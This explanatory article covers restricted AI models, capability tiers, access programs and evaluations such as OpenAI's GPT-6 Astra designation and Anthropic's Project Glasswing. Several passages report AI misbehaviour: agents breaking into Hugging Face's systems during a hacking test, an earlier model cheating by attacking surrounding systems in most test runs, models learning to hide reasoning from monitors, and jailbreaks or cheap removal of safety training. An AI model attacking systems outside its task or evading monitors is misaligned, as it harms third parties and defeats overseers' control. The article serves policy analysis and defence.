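# Restricted AI models: capability tiers and limits on who may use them, where they run and what networks they reach

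## What is restricted, and at which points

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one, that its developer or a government withholds from general use. Most restricted models belong to a higher capability tier. A capability tier is a class of models, defined by what they can do or how much computation was used to train them, that is subject to special duties or limits. Since 2026, developers have offered some versions of their most capable models only to users they have vetted, and governments have blocked or delayed others. Further rules govern where a model may run and which networks it may reach. These limits can apply to a person, a file, a data center or the model's own actions, so telling them apart requires knowing what a model physically is.

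### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Under hosted access, the file stays on the provider's machines, and people use the model over a network, through a chat application or an API (an interface by which other software sends requests). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are published with no conditions on use. One of the middle levels lets customers retrain a hosted model without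 receiving a copy.

The first public download matters most on this scale because nobody can reverse it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can still monitor use, slow or cut off users, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model after release. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. But open weights let people adapt a model to a neglected language, keep sensitive data on their own computers and study a system they could never have afforded to train.

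Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on other models can be effective. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability. The estimate is based on common benchmarks, which are a rough guide to what a model can do in practice. If it is roughly right, withholding a model gives a head start of about a year at most, unless developers of open models also withhold theirs.

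A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others run beside the model on the host's machines, mainly classifiers that screen requests and answers. A downloaded copy keeps its trained-in refusals, but users can remove them cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Hosted models can be jailbroken too. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But a host can repair a fault for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an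 open-weight model can only publish an update and hope that people install it.

An agent is a model that acts through software tools. It may run code, browse the web, edit files or hand work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's dangerous answer does none until a person acts on it. In the Singapore paper, Bengio and colleagues treat this as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

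### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

Arguments over withholding language models took shape in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model able to write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four sizes. In OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) say the company feared misuse, such as fake news or emails that impersonate someone. OpenAI released two larger sizes in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. It called this a staged release, though according to MIT Technology Review it adopted the phrase only in May, having at first simply withheld the full model. Some researchers thought the caution wise, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay prevented any misuse. Solaiman and colleagues monitored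 public forums and found talk of misuse but no direct misuse, which is equally consistent with a successful precaution and a fairly harmless model, and they admitted that they could see little of what states were doing. Meanwhile, students in Munich and at Brown University had replicated the model, and one of the two replications was published. OpenAI presented the November release as a test case for developers of later, more powerful models. In August it had already said that it expected staged release combined with private sharing among partners to matter for them.

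Staged release still ends with the file in public hands. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed keeping the file private and letting people use the model through a controlled interaction that prevents them from doing harm with it and from altering or rebuilding it to escape the controls. He argued partly that half-measures fail, citing a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the final code needed to produce text. Users either got nothing out of it or found substitute code online and got full use of it. His early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through an interface. He classed GPT-2 as mere selective disclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic, another American developer, restricted access much more tightly. It reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the test report on its new model, that the model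 could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Largely for that reason, Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to selected partners for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. A footnote added that the company's own scaling policy, which ties safeguards to capability, had not required this. The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted OpenAI, which held GPT-2 back out of general caution without knowing what the model could do, with Anthropic, which was responding to a specific, demonstrated ability.

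### Who, where, and what the model can reach

Toh and Jain complain that the debate over open and closed release conflates how capable a system may become with who may have it. The term "restricting" a model is even more ambiguous, since it can refer to limits on who may use the model, where the weights and computers may be, or what the model itself may reach on a network.

The developer of a hosted model first decides who may use it. According to Shevlane, developers can require a login, vet applicants, set different terms for different kinds of user, limit the number of requests, monitor use, and exclude people who break the rules. Cloud providers that resell the model also control access, since they can open and close their own customers' accounts. Glasswing participants, for example, can reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and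 Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Governments can intervene by law, as the United States did in June 2026 with an export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

If this limit fails, someone uses a model without authorisation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that this has already happened with Mythos, which at least one group accessed through one of Anthropic's vendors. The host can often end such access by closing the account, because the intruder has no copy of the model, but the intruder keeps anything they learned or built in the meantime. Someone who uses a model repeatedly can also come close to having a copy through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities. Just Security lists distillation as one reason Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, and concludes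 that "restricting release only buys time".

Axios (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Shevlane had anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. He seems right about copies, but his suggestion about outside bodies was a proposal, and four years later, on Axios' account, the companies were still deciding for themselves who got access.

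Some restrictions govern where a model's weights and the computers that run them may be. The developer decides which machines store the weights and how to guard them. If it rents from a cloud provider, the provider runs the buildings and much of the security. Governments can ban the export of weights or of the chips needed to run them. If these controls fail, the wrong people hold a copy of the weights, and no one can revoke their access by closing an account. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods. Because publication was already planned, the leak did little more than bring it forward. With a model that the developer never meant to publish, a thief could strip the safeguards from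 a system more capable than any open one. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring at best, since a victim may not notice that a file was copied and has reasons to keep quiet if it does. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

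What a model can reach matters even when it has no outside users and its weights stay with the developer. Before Anthropic let its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, to assure itself that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The usual way to limit a model's reach is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting outside systems. Sandboxes are used with egress controls, which limit what data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. The developer can set these limits during training and testing. Later, the job falls largely to the business that deploys the agent and the cloud provider whose network it runs on, and the Singapore paper stresses that none of these parties can secure an agent alone. A government can require all of them to set limits, and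 can bar agents from its own systems. If the limits fail, the model can act on a machine it was never given access to, perhaps a stranger's, and switching the model off does not undo what it did there. A tight sandbox also makes an agent less useful, since an agent that cannot affect outside systems cannot book, buy, publish or repair anything on them.

One limit is a poor substitute for another. Even perfect vetting of customers doesn't prevent a trustworthy customer from giving an agent too many permissions. Guarding a data centre doesn't stop an impostor who has a valid login. A sandbox protects the systems around one running copy of a model, but it doesn't restrict a stolen copy running on a thief's computer.

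### A request from abroad, and back

Suppose an engineer in Brazil wants to use a restricted model, hosted in the United States, to look for flaws in her company's software. She needs an account before she can send anything. The developer, or the cloud company that resells the model, can ask who she is, what she does and for whom, and can turn her down. If a government has barred people in her position from using the model, the provider also has to enforce that ban at this stage.

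If she has the account, her request crosses the network to the provider, which can refuse it solely because of where the connection seems to come from. The provider can also refuse it because she has used up her quota or because someone has suspended her employer's account since yesterday.

Classifiers check the request next. They can pass it on, block it, or redirect the user to another model. Anthropic adopted the third option for Fable 5, the public relative of its restricted models. Axios reported that the company blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and sends the user to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had set the filter conservatively at launch and that it would divert some legitimate security work. Such a filter is likely to catch requests like the Brazilian engineer's honest one about software flaws by mistake.

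If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. The host can also monitor the model while it works on the request. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues list several things to monitor: the hardware, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before answering. None of these methods is dependable yet. Methods for reading internal computations are not robust, and a model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning if developers train it against the monitor.

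Finding flaws in software is an agentic task, so the model will probably try to run code and open files before it replies. Each of these actions is another point at which the model can be stopped. The sandbox may not permit the action, the egress controls may block the connection, or a person may have to approve the step first. Human approval is the most intuitive of these checks, but it scales badly because people tend to trust automated systems too much and many decisions come too fast for anyone to review.

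The answer then passes through a second filter, which can cut or withhold it, before returning to Brazil. The provider may keep a record. If it later finds a pattern of misuse in the logs, it can close the account or change the rules for everybody, but it cannot recall an answer already delivered.

If the engineer had downloaded an open-weight model instead, almost all of these points would have disappeared. No one would have asked for her name or seen her request, and the only filters and sandboxes would have been those she set up herself. The model would still have come with its trained-in refusals, but she could have removed them. She would still have needed enough computing power to run it, and a chip exporter or cloud company can refuse to supply what a large model needs.

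## How a model is placed in a higher capability tier

Legislators have mostly based capability tiers on the amount of computation that training takes, which a developer can estimate in advance. The large developers base them on tests of what a model can do once it exists. Which of two models belongs in the higher tier can depend on the method used.

### Counting training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, among other duties. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Toh and Jain note that a 2023 US executive order had already used that figure for its reporting rules. A US export control on model weights also used it.

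Outsiders can estimate the count with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights in the model, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. This takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight for each token.

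The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations for a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. That is a fifth over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens. A model with 160 billion weights trained on the same amount of text as the first would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, although users might not notice much difference between the two models.

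The count appeals to legislators because it is available before training and doesn't require them to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But Toh and Jain call it a coarse measure that gets worse with time, because better algorithms extract more ability from the same computation. They would use it only as a floor, so a model could be put into a higher tier for a high count but shouldn't be kept out for a low one.

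GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably took less computation to train, according to a September 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models. If so, a legal threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Much of the explanation is the training that follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, developers train the model on problems and feedback, and teach it to reason at length before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi used pretraining results that OpenAI published in November 2026 to conclude that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come almost entirely from these later stages. The 6ND formula leaves them out, and even a count that included them would omit the computation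 a model uses while it answers.

The thresholds are still useful because they spare regulators from testing thousands of small models that nobody worries about. They help much less in sorting the few dozen models near or above them, which are the ones that developers and governments have been restricting.

### Levels of dangerous ability

OpenAI sorts its models by what they could do on their own or help someone do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

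| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and builds working exploits with no human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
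| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

(An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A hardened system is one with extra protection against attack.)

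All three High levels require OpenAI to guard the model more closely against theft. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model acting against its instructions before using it on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI's reason is that a model skilled at hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitors meant to contain it. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three abilities, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

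The border between High and Critical is less sharp than it appears in the table. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that High includes models able to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Critical cyber ability also involves such flaws, and differs mainly in how many systems the model can break and how little human help it needs. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many".

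OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. Each test has a score, set beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then judges all the evidence, not just the scores, and can ask experts for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

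Anthropic originally defined its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as numbered sets of safeguards, and a model moved to a stricter set once it passed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this logic as "if-then". For example, if a model could help people make dangerous weapons, the company should guard more strictly against misuse and theft of the weights. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, all the company's models were at ASL-2, which meant current industry practice, when it revised the scheme. A model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need ASL-3. One that could do complex AI research independently might need security at ASL-4 or higher.

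The levels now have a smaller role in Anthropic's policy. The version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), puts its notes on them in an appendix, while the main text covers risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, to judge whether a model needs further safeguards. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, says a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then use known weapons with catastrophic potential. This threshold is close to the old trigger for ASL-3, and Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

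Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its hacking ability, which neither CB threshold measures. The company therefore imposed the best-known restriction of 2026 without relying on its own tiers. OpenAI's cyber levels would have given such a decision a formal basis.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, without countermeasures, its abilities may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. Reaching one triggers tighter security for the model's weights and controls on its deployment. OpenAI's scheme also uses the word "Critical", which can cause confusion because Google DeepMind's critical level for helping amateurs make known biological weapons roughly corresponds to OpenAI's High.

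### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. About six months later, it had to decide whether its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, belonged in a higher tier.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it had monitors read the model's reasoning in every agentic use, including training. It also said it would ask government agencies and some outside safety organisations to test the model.

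By 18 August the wording had changed slightly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The question had become more urgent in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Astra was not among them, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its defences. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI delayed one large training run until 28 August.

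The designation followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives three main pieces of evidence for it. First, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws during this test. Finally, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which broke out of the browser's sandbox.

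The first condition in OpenAI's definition requires unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, but the published evidence covers essentially one browser, its code engine and one operating system. The condition also requires that no human intervene. OpenAI made a somewhat weaker claim in its September summary, that Astra worked "without a person guiding each step". The company may have had further, unpublished results. On the published evidence, though, it seems to have placed a doubtful case in the higher tier, which is the safer way to err.

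The second half of the decision was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so the safeguards depend heavily on the classifiers behind them. OpenAI also recreated conditions like those of the Hugging Face break-in, where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a broadly available version was coming.

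It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. Its April 2025 framework did not include a detailed Critical standard, and OpenAI said there it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In late October 2026, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still gave the April 2025 version as the source of the definition of Critical. OpenAI had paused some work and continued other work under stricter controls. It may have specified adequate safeguards internally in time, but outsiders have no published standard to compare them with.

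GPT-6.1 Terra, the subject of that report, also shows that a Critical rating is a poor guide to who can use a model. OpenAI rated Terra Critical in cybersecurity too, kept the protections it had built for Astra, and released it to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers at a tenth of Astra's price per token. OpenAI gave entering invoices into accounting software as an example of a suitable job. The release came less than two months after the first Critical designation. Some of the model's abilities remain restricted, and users' protection from those abilities depends on the safeguards working.

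### When models reach the top of the test

A perfect score like Astra's on ExploitBench shows that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is, and a much stronger successor would get the same score.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, simulated a company's computer network and tested models on a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network had no defenders working to stop the intruder, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could take over a well-defended company's network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version of the model did so in 6 of 10. With so few runs, two equally capable versions would show a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time by chance.

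Suppose, to simplify, that each of the 32 steps is equally hard and that a failure at any step ends the run. A model that completes 30% of runs then succeeds at about 96.3% of individual steps, and one that completes 60% succeeds at about 98.4%. In this range, a small gain in reliability doubles the score, so the test separates models well. A model that succeeds at 99.9% of steps fails at a step ten times as often as one that succeeds at 99.99%, but they would complete about 97% and 99.7% of runs, and in ten runs each would most likely score ten out of ten.

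A low score on a hard test can help rule out a higher tier. Once models reach the top score, the test no longer helps, and developers can say only that they cannot rule the higher tier out, as OpenAI did on 7 August. They can write harder tests, or compare models by time and cost, as OpenAI did when it counted the text Astra needed. They can also rely more on experts who study one model for weeks. Expert study is probably closest to what a real attacker would do, but it is slow and hard for others to repeat.

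Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Unlike an exam, perplexity has no maximum score that models will soon reach. Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. If the trend is real, models could soon reach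 a limit that looked distant in 2025. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts that it is.

Perplexity improves on counting computation in one respect because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But like computation, it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, a problem Pachocki himself listed, according to Mint's *Explained*. On OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although almost three years separate them, so a tier based on perplexity alone would have grouped them together. Developers also measure perplexity on different texts, which makes their figures hard to compare, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects small improvements near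 that limit to bring larger jumps in intelligence, so a fixed numerical step between tiers would represent a larger gain in intelligence as perplexity approached it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds based on perplexity together with other evaluations, and suggests that developers should pass the first threshold only if they can still monitor their models well enough. How good that monitoring must be is still an open question. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, left out what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would check.

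### Who should do the grading

OpenAI defined "Critical", chose the tests, ran most of them, judged the results and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. Toh and Jain acknowledge that self-assignment is fast but object that it lacks independent verification. A developer has an incentive to assign a lower tier because it means fewer delays and fewer customers turned away.

OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, the highest rating and accepted delays, which is evidence against the simplest worry, that a company will underrate its models to avoid such delays. But the rating was probably easier to get right than the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, which allowed the product to go on sale. OpenAI announced that judgement only 25 days after saying "cannot rule out". A critic had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI never stated how confident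 it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold originally described a model that assists expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In a later version, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording looks harder to meet because a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing a world-leading expert. A clause in OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and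 keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The people who do the grading also matter. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, just before the Astra decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which illustrates the objection.

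Laws based on computation determine which developers have duties, but one of the main duties is to write down how the developer will assess its own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's required framework under California's law and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice. Regulators can hold OpenAI to the published framework, but the company still makes the first measurements of dangerous abilities.

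Toh and Jain want outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. They propose three, named after what the models are for. Models in Tier 1, for learning, are deliberately limited, and anyone may use or download them. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and monitoring that tighten as ability rises. Tier 3 contains the most capable models, which only vetted organisations may use, with full records and no public weights. An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides:

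T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

The maximum prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability by declaring that the model is for schools. Including autonomy also improves on the legal thresholds, because agents can do direct damage. Toh and Jain's autonomy scale has five steps, and the top step covers systems that can acquire resources or change their own deployment.

But the rule also covers too much. Any system offered for operational use in aviation or finance belongs in Tier 3, apparently even a small model that sorts maintenance reports. The formula would also put GPT-6.1 Terra in Tier 3 on capability alone, so only vetted organisations could use it, even for routine work such as processing invoices. Better safeguards would ease the terms of access within the tier but wouldn't move the model to a lower one. OpenAI, by contrast, sells one model widely and restricts some of its abilities.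 Toh and Jain's approach is more prudent if the safeguards are unreliable, but if they are reliable, it would deny many harmless users a useful tool.

The proposal also leaves its most important details unfinished. Toh and Jain want tests of dangerous abilities to be the main factor separating Tier 2 from Tier 3, but they set no scores and point to the thresholds that developers already use. Under their equations, access should narrow as risk grows, but they don't specify how fast. They acknowledge that the science of evaluation is young and that some developers will publish weights regardless. An independent institute using the developers' definitions and the same saturated tests would face many of the doubts that OpenAI faced over Astra, although it would have no product to sell. US agencies have taken a step toward independent assessment with a classified benchmark for designating models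 by cyber ability.

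## Giving vetted users a less restricted version

A programmer checking their own code and an attacker planning to break into it can send a model the same request. OpenAI gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and acknowledges there that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work. Because the wording doesn't show the sender's intent, a developer can consider who the sender is. Trusted access programs do this, and give verified users a model with fewer safeguards. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering their models at several levels, and a customer's level depends mostly on what it can prove about itself.

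### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly honest users

Suppose a model receives a million requests about software security, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones will block 990 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. Ten malicious requests get through, and about 91% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

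The share of blocks that are correct is

P = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. When b is very small, the false alarms swamp everything else. For half of the blocks to be correct in this example, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% without catching fewer attackers.

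Vetting instead lowers b, the share of requests that are malicious. Suppose identity checks make malicious requests a hundred times rarer, so that a million requests from vetted users include ten. The same classifier would raise about a thousand false alarms for each attack it stopped. If the developer switched it off for this group, those ten malicious requests would get through, as many as the classifier misses in a million requests from the general public.

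The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, because nobody has published a figure for how much vetting reduces misuse. The calculation also treats all malicious requests as equally harmful, although a corrupt professional could probably do more with an unfiltered model than an amateur could. And it treats each request separately, whereas a determined attacker will send many and learn from the refusals. A developer therefore has reason to keep records of what vetted users do, even after relaxing the filters for them.

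### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its pilot on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Ordinary users got a version with refusal training and classifiers. People who wanted to do riskier security work could go through identity and trust checks. Researchers who needed a still more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. Even trusted users were not allowed to use the models to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without authorisation.

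OpenAI soon began to make separate versions of its models for this work. In April it gave one of them, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The two bodies were to test its safeguards and its hacking ability. OpenAI also made a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for vetted defenders to use when hunting for bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks, Axios reported in June. The company later planned a similar split between general and selected users for GPT-6 Astra.

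### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of users. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

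The model had already found several flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have since patched both flaws.

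On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose partners based on the damage that an attack on their code could do, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

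Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before then, so its success depends on how many flaws the partners repaired in time, but most of the published figures are for flaws found.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Thailand's computer emergency team cited 6,202 such flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Anthropic later said in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that some of the participating organisations had reported at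 least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

The earlier count included only serious flaws and the later one apparently includes flaws of any severity, so the two figures don't show a thirteenfold increase since May. 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the organisations checked the 129,000 flaws themselves and no independent party audited the figure. Anthropic did not publish the severity of the flaws or the share that had been repaired, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

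The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint about Anthropic's first status report in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, found something "fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic did publish a ledger of the flaws it had disclosed on 22 May, but did not update it until the program was nearly five months old, according to Garrity (2026), a security researcher who has tracked the project since its launch.

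Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Both could be right, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. If both are, the case for withholding the model is stronger than the case that it is especially useful to defenders, who mainly need to find and fix flaws.

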